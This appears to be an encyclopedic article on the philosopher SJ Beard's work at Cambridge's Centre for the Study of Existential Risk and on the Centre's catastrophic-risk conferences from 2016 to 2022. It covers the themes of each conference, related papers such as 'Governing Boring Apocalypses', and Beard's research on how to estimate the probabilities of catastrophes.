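# SJ Beard and the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk

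## SJ Beard's post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk is a meeting for people who study, or try to reduce, threats to humanity as a whole. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has held it every two years since 2016. SJ Beard, a philosopher who previously published as Simon Beard and uses they/them pronouns, worked at CSER for most of that time. For some years they were CSER's Academic Programme Manager, and the job included helping to organise the conferences.

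Martin Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, founded CSER in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. They wanted to devote a small part of the university's intellectual resources to what CSER's *About us* calls "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". The Centre studies dangers from biology, from damage to the environment and from artificial intelligence, as well as ways of managing extreme risks from technology as a whole. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, so the Centre was still very young when it held the 2016 conference.

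An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might not recover. One example is an engineered virus that kills everyone. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm on a global scale, whether or not it threatens human survival. One example is a nuclear war that kills most people but leaves enough of them to rebuild. Existential Risk Studies is the academic field that treats such risks as a class, across disciplines.

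### From Parfit to Cambridge

Beard came to the subject through *Reasons and Persons*, in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was much worse than the step from peace to the first, even though it adds far fewer deaths, because survivors of the first war could in time restore civilisation, while the second would leave no survivors. Beard read the book "from cover to cover", as they recalled in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with a written summary, and wrote a doctorate on its fourth part.

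That part concerns population ethics, which asks how to compare possible futures that differ in how many people live and how well they live. One puzzle in the field, which bears on extinction, imagines a community that uses up its resources. People born centuries later have poorer lives that are still worth living. But the decision also changed who had children and when, so these people would never have existed if the community had conserved, and nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the community has done nothing bad, and by similar reasoning extinction does no harm to people who are never born. Shortly before his death, Parfit proposed that existing may not be *better for* a person than not existing, but a good life is still *good for* the person who has it, while non-existence has nothing good about it. Beard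 and the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek have argued that this explains why extinction would still be wrong. Beard also told the podcast that most people think Parfit's solution makes no sense.

Beard wanted more than theory. After a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, they did research for think tanks and NGOs and worked freelance in the House of Lords, looking for peers who needed help with a speech. "None of these people wanted a philosopher," Beard said of that time. They then took a master's degree in philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics (LSE), followed by their doctorate. The podcast's summary says the doctorate was at Oxford, but the CSER and University of Cambridge biographies of Beard both say it was at the LSE. Beard stood for parliament as a Liberal Democrat in 2015. Their first research post was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,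 on a project about population ethics in theory and practice. Almost as soon as they started there, they applied for a longer job at CSER.

In October 2015, CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* advertised a post on the evaluation of extreme technological risk, to start in January 2016 under the guidance of the economist Partha Dasgupta and funded until September 2018. The topics included population ethics and the limits of cost-benefit analysis. CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that then housed CSER, described Beard's research there in closely matching terms. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which covers the year to August, lists Beard as a team member. Beard therefore joined between January and August 2016, almost certainly in the advertised post.

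CSER advertised for an Academic Programme Manager in September 2018, and Beard was promoted to the role, starting in April 2019, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* (2019).

The evidence conflicts on when Beard left the programme post. In January 2025 CSER listed them among its full-time staff only as a Senior Research Associate. That alone proves little, since the programme post was itself a Senior Research Associate position and Beard had used the two titles together. But the same list has Haydn Belfield as Academic Project Manager and Paul Ingram as a former Academic Programme Manager, so CSER did record such roles, and Beard had probably given theirs up by then. *Dr SJ Beard*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), a Cambridge body that connects researchers with policymakers, still gives the older title. The profile is weak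 evidence because CSaP's matching list of members, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, still has Luke Kemp as a Research Associate, although CSER already counted Kemp among its alumni in January 2025.

Beard's staff post most likely ended during 2025. The priest and college dean Stephen Cherry, reviewing Beard's book *Existential Hope* that December, wrote that Beard "worked at this centre for a decade" (Cherry 2025, *Book review*), which fits a stay from 2016 to 2025. In Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, a first-person biography from about the same time, Beard gives their Cambridge position as Research Affiliate at the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the larger body to which CSER has belonged since 2023. Beard still held the programme title at the end of 2021 but no longer held it by January 2025.

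### What the programme post covered

CSER originally advertised the post in *Hiring Senior Research Associate* (2018). It wanted someone to manage its postdoctoral researchers, coordinate research programmes and their budgets, seek funding, contribute to strategy, represent the Centre's work externally, and continue publishing research. It promised a high degree of independence and three years of funding. The listed duties did not include conferences, but according to the CSaP profile, Beard's job includes helping to coordinate communications, fundraising and policy engagement, and helping to organise conferences, public lectures and visitor programmes. Beard shared this work with colleagues, and the job title alone is not evidence that Beard chose a particular speaker or theme.

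Between October 2019 and January 2020, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020), the Centre held three public lectures. The first was by Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency; the others were by Zia Mian, a physicist and disarmament scholar, and Grethe Helene Evjen, who helped set up the Svalbard seed vault. Visiting scholars stayed for anything from a few days to several months, and the Centre held a seminar on work in progress most weeks. It also announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust. The report does not name an organiser for any of the lectures or visits. It does record that Beard led a seminar on the Centre's approach to politics and power, travelled with Kemp to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and attended a meeting of scientists and activists from Extinction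 Rebellion, the climate protest movement.

Beard's role in smaller meetings is clearer. In May 2019, within weeks of starting, they led a workshop with two London think tanks, IPPR and Demos, on responses to catastrophic climate change. A week later Beard led another, where philosophers and economists worked on methods for evaluating extreme risks. Over the summer a visiting intern, Siebe Rozendal, worked with Beard on how to divide research between extinction and collapse.

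In the same reorganisation of April 2019, Catherine Rhodes became Executive Director, with primary responsibility for research and operations, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became Co-Director. They had overall charge of the Centre, while the programme manager worked with them and led a substantial share of the research projects. Belfield's similarly named job, Academic Project Manager, was separate. By 2021 CSER also had a deputy director. *Senior Research Associate* (2021), CSER's advertisement for another programme manager, placed the post in the senior management team with the Executive Director and the Deputy Director. The new manager would run major projects, supervise postdoctoral researchers, plan and raise funds. The advertisement does not describe the deputy director's duties, so the division between deputy and programme manager is less clear than that between programme manager and director.

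Paul Ingram became a second Academic Programme Manager at CSER in late 2021. CSER said it made the appointment because its research programmes were becoming more ambitious and diverse and needed more coordination. Ingram had worked on nuclear disarmament as director of the British American Security Information Council, a transatlantic think tank, from 2007 to 2019, and had earlier taught systems approaches at the Open University. CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022) describes him as working on A Science of Global Risk, the research project that included the 2020 and 2022 conferences, whereas Beard's profiles describe Beard as working across the Centre's projects. The two may have divided the work this way, though neither profile sets out such a division. They also worked together, and CSER's *How to Think About the End of the World* announced a joint talk by them to the Open University's philosophers.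 From late 2021, a decision by "the Academic Programme Manager" could have come from either Beard or Ingram.

### A workshop on unknown probabilities

Beard was bringing people together well before it was part of their job. In May 2017, as a postdoctoral researcher, they ran a three-day event in Cambridge, "Risk, Uncertainty and Catastrophe Scenarios", with Kai Spiekermann of the LSE. PhilEvents lists them both as organisers.

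The organisers focused on a weakness in cost-benefit analysis, the usual way of weighing risks. It multiplies the size of a possible loss by its probability, so it gives little guidance when the probability is very uncertain. If a disaster would cost *L* and its probability can only be placed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is anywhere from 0.0001*L* to 0.01*L*. A government can learn very little from this hundredfold range about how much to spend on prevention. The organisers' main example was runaway climate change. They cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who had warned of an uncertain chance that it could devastate the planet, and a line of thought, going back at least to the philosopher Hans Jonas, that even improbable existential risks call for a fundamentally different treatment.

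From there they asked contributors three questions. How should people act when they believe a catastrophe is possible but cannot reliably estimate its probability? How much should they worry about the worst case? What should they do when experts disagree about whether the catastrophe can happen at all? I think the last question is the most awkward for anyone hoping to fix cost-benefit analysis with better numbers, because the experts then disagree about whether there is a risk to estimate.

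The workshop took place at the Pitt Building on 9 and 10 May, with papers from an open call, according to the University of Nottingham's *Risk, Uncertainty and Catastrophe Scenarios*. Trinity College hosted one public lecture on the evening before the workshop and another on its last evening. Doyne Farmer, of the Oxford Martin School, spoke on a new economics and how it could reduce risk, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked whether overpopulation drives climate change. Anyone could register for the workshop by writing to Beard, whereas CSER's workshops the previous autumn had been by invitation only. Spiekermann continued the collaboration by spending January to March 2019 at the Centre, working on a paper about irreversible losses, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019).

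### Curiosity, vulnerability and wide reading

People used to ask Beard what they should be most worried about. In an interview with CSER, Beard said their answer was that worry is not very motivating, so "why not be curious instead?" Beard later gave a talk on "existential hope", the possibility that humanity is the first species able to foresee its own destruction and shape its future to avoid it. In announcing the talk, CSER called the risk of extinction or collapse very real and presented hope as another way of looking at the same problems.

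Beard also said in the interview that the more they worked on existential risk, the less they focused on particular problems and the more they saw broad kinds of vulnerability that people create through how they organise their societies. Eight billion people who depend on complex supply chains and a few types of food are vulnerable to both volcanic eruptions and pandemics, and work on each hazard separately can miss this shared weakness.

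Climate change was Beard's main example on the podcast. Beard and colleagues had collected every numerical estimate of a global catastrophe they could find and examined how each was produced. Some good methods were not being used, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure, identify the immediate causes that could produce it, alone or together, and then do the same for each cause. Beard said nobody had tried it on catastrophic climate change. Research on the worst cases focused on extreme warming of 15 to 20 degrees, but Beard thought a chain of ordinary failures was more likely, in which drought and soil erosion reduce harvests, scarcity strains governments, and those governments mismanage what is left or go to war over it. Covid-19 partly tested how fragile these systems are, and Beard acknowledged that the food system had withstood it. One shock of one kind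 is not conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that global systems are always close to breaking.

This way of thinking favours conference sessions on food, law or politics over a separate panel for each hazard, although Beard did not draw that conclusion in the interview. Beard recommended that newcomers read Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*, a history of Bayes's theorem and a book on heredity alongside Rees's *Our Final Century* and Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world". Beard said the problems are too complex for anyone who understands just one thing, so a researcher has to be "an intellectual omnivore".

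## The 2016 and 2018 conferences: gathering a research community and naming its problems

The first Cambridge conference, "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?", met at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016. Jaan Tallinn called the people who worked on such dangers, inside and outside universities, the "xrisk ecosystem" (x-risk is short for existential risk). The group had grown quickly over the previous five years, and CSER wanted to bring its members together and ask where they should direct their efforts for the rest of the decade and beyond.

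Researchers studying catastrophic risk did not yet form a single field in 2016. An outline of the conference from Cambridge Global Food Security (2016), another research centre at the university, describes scientists from different disciplines, security researchers and governance specialists who still had much to learn from one another. An expert on pathogens and an expert on machine learning might both worry about a technology that could kill vast numbers of people, yet have read none of the same papers.

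The first day covered artificial intelligence, the second damage to the climate and biodiversity, and the third bioengineering. Each day addressed the same three questions: what people know about these risks and how to reduce them, what they can learn from earlier attempts to engage universities, industry and governments, and what they should do next. The second question gave people in each field a chance to study the other fields' past campaigns.

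The organising committee consisted of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Julius Weitzdörfer, Catherine Rhodes, Huw Price, Victoria Krakovna and Seb Farquhar. Beard, who had joined CSER earlier that year, was not on the committee or CSER's list of keynote speakers. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported this conference and the next through CSER's project Managing Extreme Technological Risks. CRASSH published a call for papers from graduate, early-career and mid-career researchers, who would present on the second day.

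### Lessons from AI, insurance and salmon

Krakovna worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that helped fund the conference, and spoke about how AI safety had become respectable. Five years earlier, anyone who raised the subject risked looking like a crank, but by 2016 leading AI researchers openly supported the work. According to Beth Barnes (2017), in *What can x-risk learn from established fields?*, a post based on notes taken during the talks, Krakovna credited three things. A conference in Puerto Rico had brought the key people together in a relaxed setting, the Chatham House rule had let them speak freely there because others could repeat what was said but not who said it, and researchers had written a concrete agenda that connected the worry to technical problems in mainstream AI. Krakovna recommended that different organisations keep trying different tactics in the hope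 that at least one would work, and that safety researchers present their papers at the main machine learning conferences.

This approach suits a small profession like AI research, where a few dozen people could change what researchers felt able to discuss. It suits climate change less well, because too many people make the decisions that drive it to gather at one retreat. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, gave the other AI keynote, "The Limits of AI".

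Rowan Douglas, of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, took an example from reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. In the 1990s the industry adopted engineers' models of catastrophes and stopped basing its prices on the latest disaster. When modellers revised their estimate of how quickly hurricanes lose energy over the US coast, prices soon moved. Disasters in 2011 were very expensive, but prices held steady because the losses were within the range the models predicted. Barnes thought insurance might also make the developers of risky technologies pay for the danger they create.

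The comparison with reinsurance is limited because there are no past human extinctions to check a model against, whereas reinsurers can check a hurricane model against many past storms. No insurer could pay out after human extinction, either. The method is more useful for smaller failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the effect of solar storms on electricity grids, which participants discussed.

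The lecture on conservation was about evidence that failed to influence a decision. It was probably "Avoiding Species Extinction", by Peter Kareiva, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Scientists had spent $250 million studying the decline of salmon in the Snake River, in the north-western United States. They found that removing dams would not be enough to save the fish. But dams caught the public's attention, and all the publicity and eventual investment went to them. Kareiva also answered questions on the second day with the climate physicist Tim Palmer and the biodiversity researcher Tim Newbold, in the University of Cambridge's *Session 2 Q&A* (2017).

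Barnes drew several lessons about communication. One came from a study, cited in a talk on biodiversity, which found that uncertainty about where a tipping point lies harms cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad its effects will be. Barnes therefore suggested giving people clear limits to stay within, even if the limits are artificial. This advice is risky for scientists, because people who discover that one limit was invented have good reason to doubt others.

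### The special issue of Futures

The main result of the conference was a special issue of the journal *Futures*, edited by Adrian Currie, a philosopher then at CSER. It contains fifteen papers, including the introduction, and according to CSER many began as presentations in 2016. Several keynote speakers contributed. Claire Craig, the Royal Society's director of science policy, wrote that politicians fear failing to act when they should have, while scientists fear reporting a finding that turns out not to be robust. Jo Husbands, of the US National Academies, argued that scientists should treat the possible misuse of their research as part of their ordinary professional responsibility, much as they treat plagiarism.

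In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to the issue, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that researchers had concentrated on "knock out" events such as asteroid strikes, pandemics and the arrival of artificial superintelligence. They wanted more work on slow declines and chains of failures, and cited research on mass extinctions suggesting that an asteroid or a volcano causes a catastrophe only when ecological communities have already lost resilience. They also called for more creativity and more work across disciplines, since there is little data on events that have rarely or never happened. And they wanted researchers to move from studying risks to reducing them, which means learning to work with policymakers, technology leaders and the public.

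One paper in the issue, by Shahar Avin and colleagues, offers a practical way to widen the subject. According to the summary in CSER (2018), it classifies catastrophes by the critical systems affected, how the damage spreads, and the failures of prevention or mitigation that let it happen. This scheme groups a volcanic winter with a crop disease because both threaten the food supply.

The contributors did not all agree about priorities. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, who wrote about the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, thought speculation about general AI was premature and drew attention away from the specialised AI already in use. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who conceded that it may be difficult to set strict bounds on what the field covers, replied that attention to different risks need not be zero-sum and that a thriving field can study near and distant threats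 together. That may be true over decades, but a research centre that can afford two new posts this year still has to choose.

In another paper, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan examined how various countries represent future generations in government and recommended an all-party parliamentary group for the UK, which they launched in January 2018. They might have chosen something so modest because related work on future generations, according to Barnes's notes from the conference, had found that politically powerful bodies were more likely to be abolished at the next election than less ambitious ones. An all-party group is an informal association of MPs and peers with no power to make law, so a new government has little reason to get rid of it. Beard and Weitzdörfer both spoke at one of the group's events in 2018, on infrastructure and its resilience.

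Beard has no paper in the special issue. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thank Beard, Emma Bates and Haydn Belfield for comments on drafts of the introduction.

### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, made the most thorough case in the issue against concentrating on sudden disasters. They had presented the paper at the 2016 conference. Their central idea came from disaster studies:

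Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society the hazard strikes, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the point of contact between the two, such as a city built in an earthquake zone. Without exposure, as when an earthquake strikes an empty desert, a hazard harms nobody.

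Liu and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, so it is a way of organising thought rather than a calculation. Because the formula multiplies its three factors, halving any one of them halves the risk. A government that cannot prevent a volcanic eruption can therefore still reduce the risk by preparing alternative sources of food, which would also help after a nuclear war. Liu and colleagues accept that there are exceptions. If a physics experiment went wrong and made this part of space uninhabitable, preparation would be useless, and the only defence would be not to run the experiment.

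They then classified vulnerabilities by how they arise, partly to show where law and policy could help.

| Type of vulnerability | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From the nature of human existence | People need a constant supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | From a failure to act | Nobody has built a defence against asteroids |
| Active | From careless or badly designed action | Much of the world depends on a few staple crops |
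| Intentional | From a deliberate choice | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on warning of an attack |

The nuclear example is the least obvious. A state ready to launch on warning may start a war over a false alarm. It accepts some of that danger on purpose, because weapons that could never go off would not deter anyone.

The authors also applied their approach to AI, where they thought researchers had concentrated on a future superintelligence that escapes human control. A much more limited AI surveillance system could help a government catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a dictatorship could also use it to find its opponents. If the system revealed where a nuclear power hides its weapons, it could weaken deterrence, since a rival might hope to destroy them in a first strike. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues worried about simple technical solutions. A government that pays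 for more vaccine production may feel it has dealt with pandemics and do nothing about the public distrust that stops people from following health advice.

Their historical evidence is weaker. They cited research on earlier civilisations, many of which declined slowly and for several reasons at once. This supports the claim that a society can collapse without a sudden catastrophe. They also suggested that slow routes to extinction may be more probable than sudden ones, but they gave no estimate to support this, and the collapses they cited did not end humanity. They could reply that past collapses were regional, whereas a failure of today's connected world might leave nobody outside it to rebuild.

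Beard came to hold a similar view. In a 2020 report with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, they called for a move away from "a hazard-focused conception of risk", according to CSER (2020). Beard later included the boring apocalypses paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), which they edited with Tom Hobson. An introductory note there calls the paper's approach "now widely adopted". Editors have an interest in presenting what they reprint as important, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also builds on the paper to study how narrow AI could contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe.

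### Four shared problems in 2018

The second conference took place at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018. This time the organisers divided the programme by problems that researchers face whatever hazard they study, rather than by hazard. The four problems were evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. CSER says the meeting built on recommendations from 2016 but does not list them.

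The difference affected who would learn from whom. In 2016 a climate scientist could spend a day finding out how far other environmental researchers had got. In 2018 a specialist in ice sheets and someone estimating the chance of nuclear war had a reason to learn from each other, because both had too little evidence. The new design left less time for the science of any one hazard, and some methods do not transfer well, because ice follows physical laws while the outbreak of a war depends on what leaders decide. No source connects the change to the boring apocalypses paper, although that paper also shifted attention away from hazards.

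Access also changed. The conference was by invitation only, and about eighty people were invited. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, explains in *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018) that CSER wanted a mix of people from inside and outside the field because other fields had already faced many of the same difficulties. IIASA says the final goal was to work out how to establish a new interdisciplinary sub-field that could tackle extreme technological risks systematically.

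Rhodes introduced the conference. CSER published films of that introduction and ten other talks. It did not assign the talks to the four challenges, but most of the titles clearly fit one.

**Evaluation and impact.** Researchers need to judge how bad a catastrophe would be, and whether their own work makes one less likely. The second is hard because a prevented catastrophe leaves nothing to observe. Matthew Rendall's talk on discounting and the "ecological fallacy" is relevant to the first. Economists often give future losses less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a hundred deaths a century from now count for about as much as five today. One common reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer. The ecological fallacy is to assume that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. Future people may be richer on average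 across all possible futures, but destitute in those where a catastrophe has happened. Silja Vöneky discussed evaluation from the standpoint of international law.

**Evidence.** Beard spoke on this challenge, continuing the subject of their 2017 workshop on unknown probabilities. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), a working paper with the same title as the talk, reviewed the methods people use to estimate such risks. It suggested that researchers think harder about what kind of probability they are using, rank methods by quality, make more use of structured expert judgement, and report how confident they are in each estimate. Reporting confidence matters because "one in a thousand" looks the same whether it comes from a well-tested model or a guess.

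Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox developed the work into *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020). They found that people in the field often relied on badly made estimates even when better ones existed. They particularly recommended the Delphi technique, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. This limits the influence of the most outspoken experts, but it cannot supply knowledge the group lacks. Seth Baum also spoke about making the most of limited evidence, and Tamsin Edwards gave a talk on Antarctica and rising seas that asked how soon an "ice apocalypse" would come.

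Karin Kuhlemann compared "sexy" risks with "unsexy" ones, such as overpopulation and the disappearance of insects. Her subtitle named "creeping normalcy" as part of the problem, meaning that people get used to a change if it happens slowly enough. Her argument was close to the one about boring apocalypses. It also sharpened the question of scope that the *Futures* introduction had left open, because a field that takes in every slow decline may end up studying most of what is wrong with the world. Andrew Maynard used the science fiction film *Ex Machina* to discuss the place of imagination in risk research.

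**Communication.** Alexandra Freeman spoke on how to communicate existential risks responsibly. This problem had come up at the 2016 conference but had not been settled. One suggestion there was to borrow techniques from marketing, such as showing people what climate change could do to their home town, though Barnes had acknowledged that many would find such techniques manipulative. Kristel Fourie spoke on understanding risk in order to communicate it. Peter Ho spoke on "black elephants", disasters that everyone can see coming but people treat as a surprise when they happen.

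Talks filled the mornings, and each afternoon participants chose between two workshops. One guest, an Australian painter interested in military technology, found the event reassuring despite its subject because the discussion was open and inquisitive. The painter told the communication workshop that they were no expert on existential risk but tried to make pictures that raise questions and prompt people to do their own research. Beard later expressed much the same idea in advising people to be curious instead of worried.

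Beard and Rhodes wrote the conference report, with contributions from six colleagues. CSER's pages on the 2018 meeting name no organising committee, so the talk and the report are Beard's only documented contributions to it. The report came out nearly two years after the meeting, when Beard was Academic Programme Manager. In the summary on CSER's website, Beard and Rhodes conclude that the conference helped the Centre to learn from other disciplines, face some of the practical difficulties of its work and see what it was already doing well. They also valued the links it made with other communities that could contribute to "the developing 'science' of existential risk research". They put "science" in quotation marks, but CSER named its next project A Science of Global Risk, without them. The summary gives no separate conclusions on the four challenges.

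## The 2020 and 2022 conferences: a look back at the field, then an open programme

CSER planned its third conference for 6 and 7 April 2020, but postponed it because of Covid-19 and held it online from 16 to 19 November, for invited participants only. The conference took its title, "2020 Hindsight: Our Final Century Revisited", from Martin Rees's 2003 book.

Rees recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that his British publisher deleted the question mark he had put after *Our Final Century*, and that the American publishers changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because "Americans seek instant gratification". He argued that this is the first of the Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere. He worried especially that individuals and small groups with advanced technology might cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose.

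According to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020* (2020), CSER wanted to use the book's themes to reflect on how the study of global catastrophic risk had grown. The book dated from 2003, so participants could check its warnings against what had happened since. Several of the seven session descriptions question the book's emphasis or its place in the field. This suggests that CSER wanted something more critical than a tribute, which the event could easily have become because Rees had co-founded CSER and was giving the keynote.

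### A fifty-fifty chance

One session discussed the book's most famous claim, that humanity has an even chance of reaching 2100 without a truly global catastrophe. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.7% a year from 2003. Other scholars had made their own predictions, with no sign of agreement. On the session's page, *50/50*, CSER asks whether researchers should produce such numbers at all and, if so, how.

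It mentions several methods. One, the doomsday argument, is purely analytical. If your place in the order of all human births is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%. In that case, the total number of people who ever live will be less than twenty times the number born so far. With roughly 100 billion births to date, that gives a limit of 2 trillion. The result depends on treating yourself as a random draw from all of humanity, including people not yet born, and many philosophers reject that step.

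Another method uses large sets of data, such as the geological record. If eruptions of a certain size happen once every 50,000 years on average, the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 500. This works quite well for volcanoes but not for engineered viruses, which have no such record. In a third method, experts weigh all the evidence and give a subjective probability, the kind of estimate Beard's earlier work on methods had tried to improve.

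The session also addressed which event to predict. Extinction is well defined, while "civilisation collapse" and "global catastrophe" are less so. The difference matters for Rees's estimate, which CSER has described in two ways. CSER's *Doomsday Clock 2020* (2020) gives humanity an even chance of "making it through the 21st century", whereas the session description gives it an even chance of getting through it without a global catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed three billion people would count as a failure under the second description but not the first. The earlier piece also says that the estimate once seemed remarkably pessimistic and now seemed "increasingly optimistic", and cites the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had just set at 100 seconds to midnight. The Clock expresses a panel's judgement of danger and gives no probability, so it cannot show that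 Rees's number was too high or too low.

Nancy Connell, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, compared the risks from the life sciences in 2003 and 2020. Karim Jebari, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, spoke on "Existential risks and crunches". Jebari probably used "crunch" in Nick Bostrom's sense of an outcome in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential.

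### Between error and terror

Rees had argued that scientists' mistakes are at least as troubling as terrorism. The session on global justice dealt with injustice, a cause of risk that fits neither category because elites often create it deliberately but seldom intend its effect on global risk. According to CSER's *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk*, inequality and discrimination affect how people perceive risks, who can respond to them, what incentives people have to operate safely, and how likely humanity is to recover.

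Bentley Allan, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, spoke on inequality and the energy transition, and Ndidi Nwaneri, a consultant on social development, spoke on extreme poverty and catastrophic risk. CSER was also beginning to research the subject itself, having hired Alex McLaughlin earlier that year to work on moral questions that involve both global justice and existential risk.

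Jones later made the fullest version of the argument in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’* (2023), using climate change as the main example. The United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3%. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%. Yet poorer countries are more exposed to the damage and less able to pay for protection. Badly designed remedies can make this worse. When governments encouraged ethanol fuel, for instance, food crops went into fuel and poor communities faced higher food prices.

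The session's claim that injustice makes a catastrophe more likely needs more support than these figures, which show only that climate change is unfair. The most plausible link is that the people who cause most of the emissions have less reason to stop if they suffer least from them. The link is harder to see for an asteroid, although inequality could still affect who recovers from the impact. Jones also pointed out that justice matters in choosing a defence. Rees had considered whether an oppressive police state might be the "least-bad safeguard" against people misusing dangerous technology, though he acknowledged that the idea was deeply unpalatable. A government with that much control would itself be a danger.

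### The other five sessions

The session on the years before 2000 started from the complaint that researchers treat *Our Final Century* as one of their field's founding works and overlook everyone who came before. CSER's *CCCR 2020* (2020) names Mary Shelley, H. G. Wells, the physicist Leo Szilard and the environmental scientist Rachel Carson among the pioneers. It raises the question of what today's researchers can learn from them, and the concern that the next generation might dismiss current work just as quickly. One speaker, Francesco Calogero, led Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work against nuclear weapons, when it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He argued that nuclear deterrence increases the risk of catastrophe. The other speaker, Malcolm Potts, called for immediate action to slow population growth.

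"Are we nearly there yet?" was about whether it is enough to consider this century or whether people already need to think about surviving the heat death of the universe. Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about how much is at stake in the long run, and the linguist Sheri Wells-Jensen asked who would be there.

"Threats without enemies" was about asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and solar flares. CSER treated them as a baseline for judging other risks, because humanity has always lived with them. It asked how worried people should be, what would happen in such a disaster, and how better surveillance had changed the picture. Doug Erwin, a palaeobiologist at the Smithsonian Institution, looked at how life had responded to past crises. Lindley Johnson, NASA's Planetary Defense Officer, asked what would have happened if the dinosaurs had had a space programme. Asteroids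 give the most reason for optimism, since astronomers can spot many of them years in advance and people might be able to deflect them, which is not possible with volcanic eruptions.

The speakers on governing science discussed who should be responsible for preventing mistakes in research that could harm everyone. CSER's *Governing Science* notes that many scientists see such questions as frustrating distractions. In *Science governance*, Parkinson (2020) argued for setting research priorities and communicating catastrophic risks better. Heather Roff of Johns Hopkins compared cultures and types of regime.

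The last session, on environmental collapse, covered how economies and societies damage the environment and make themselves more vulnerable to that damage. According to CSER's *Global Catastrophic Environmental Risks*, the need for action was indisputable, but the causes and scale of the threat were still debated. The anthropologist Jason Hickel argued for degrowth, a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. Veerabhadran Ramanathan spoke on existential risks from climate change, and Joan Diamond on the collapse of civilisation.

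None of the seven titles names artificial intelligence, which had a whole day in 2016. CSER did mention AI alongside climate change as a risk that comes from long-term progress, and the description of the session on science includes computer science. The Centre was clearly interested in AI, since three of the six researchers it had just welcomed worked on it. The titles may leave it out because the sessions took their themes from Rees's book. Even so, the omission is strange for a conference about the field's development since 2003, because AI safety had become respectable in that time.

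CSER's pages for the sessions list sixteen speakers, not including Beard, and no convenors. CSER announced the conference in its report for May to September 2020, again without naming an organiser. Beard probably had some role in the planning, since they held the programme post throughout that year and the job included helping with conferences, but no source describes that role.

Several of the speakers later wrote for *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field that marked CSER's tenth anniversary. Erwin and Johnson co-wrote the chapter on natural risks, Connell contributed to the one on biosecurity, and Wells-Jensen wrote with Beard about including everyone in efforts to reduce risk. Beard and Bronson (2023) told the field's history through the changing time on the Doomsday Clock. People affiliated or associated with CSER wrote most of the book,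 so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that four outside speakers from 2020 contributed.

### Three days in 2022

The fourth conference took place at Jesus College from 19 to 21 April 2022, and this time anyone could follow it online for free. It presented the methods and findings of A Science of Global Risk, the project that had followed Managing Extreme Technological Risks. CSER (2022) describes the project as a test of the hypothesis that protecting humanity's future requires a rigorous and creative science that is open to diverse groups and can produce proposals governments could adopt within existing policy. Its researchers worked on forecasting and modelling risks, designing practical solutions, and finding more people who would use the results.

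Each day had much the same structure. A senior member of CSER's staff opened with a broad question, then a researcher explained one of the Centre's methods and ran an afternoon workshop on it.

| Day | Opening talk | Method and workshop | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future risks | Jessica Bland on how imagined worlds build resilience | Luke Kemp on foresight, with a workshop on biological risks | Forecasting risks from AI |
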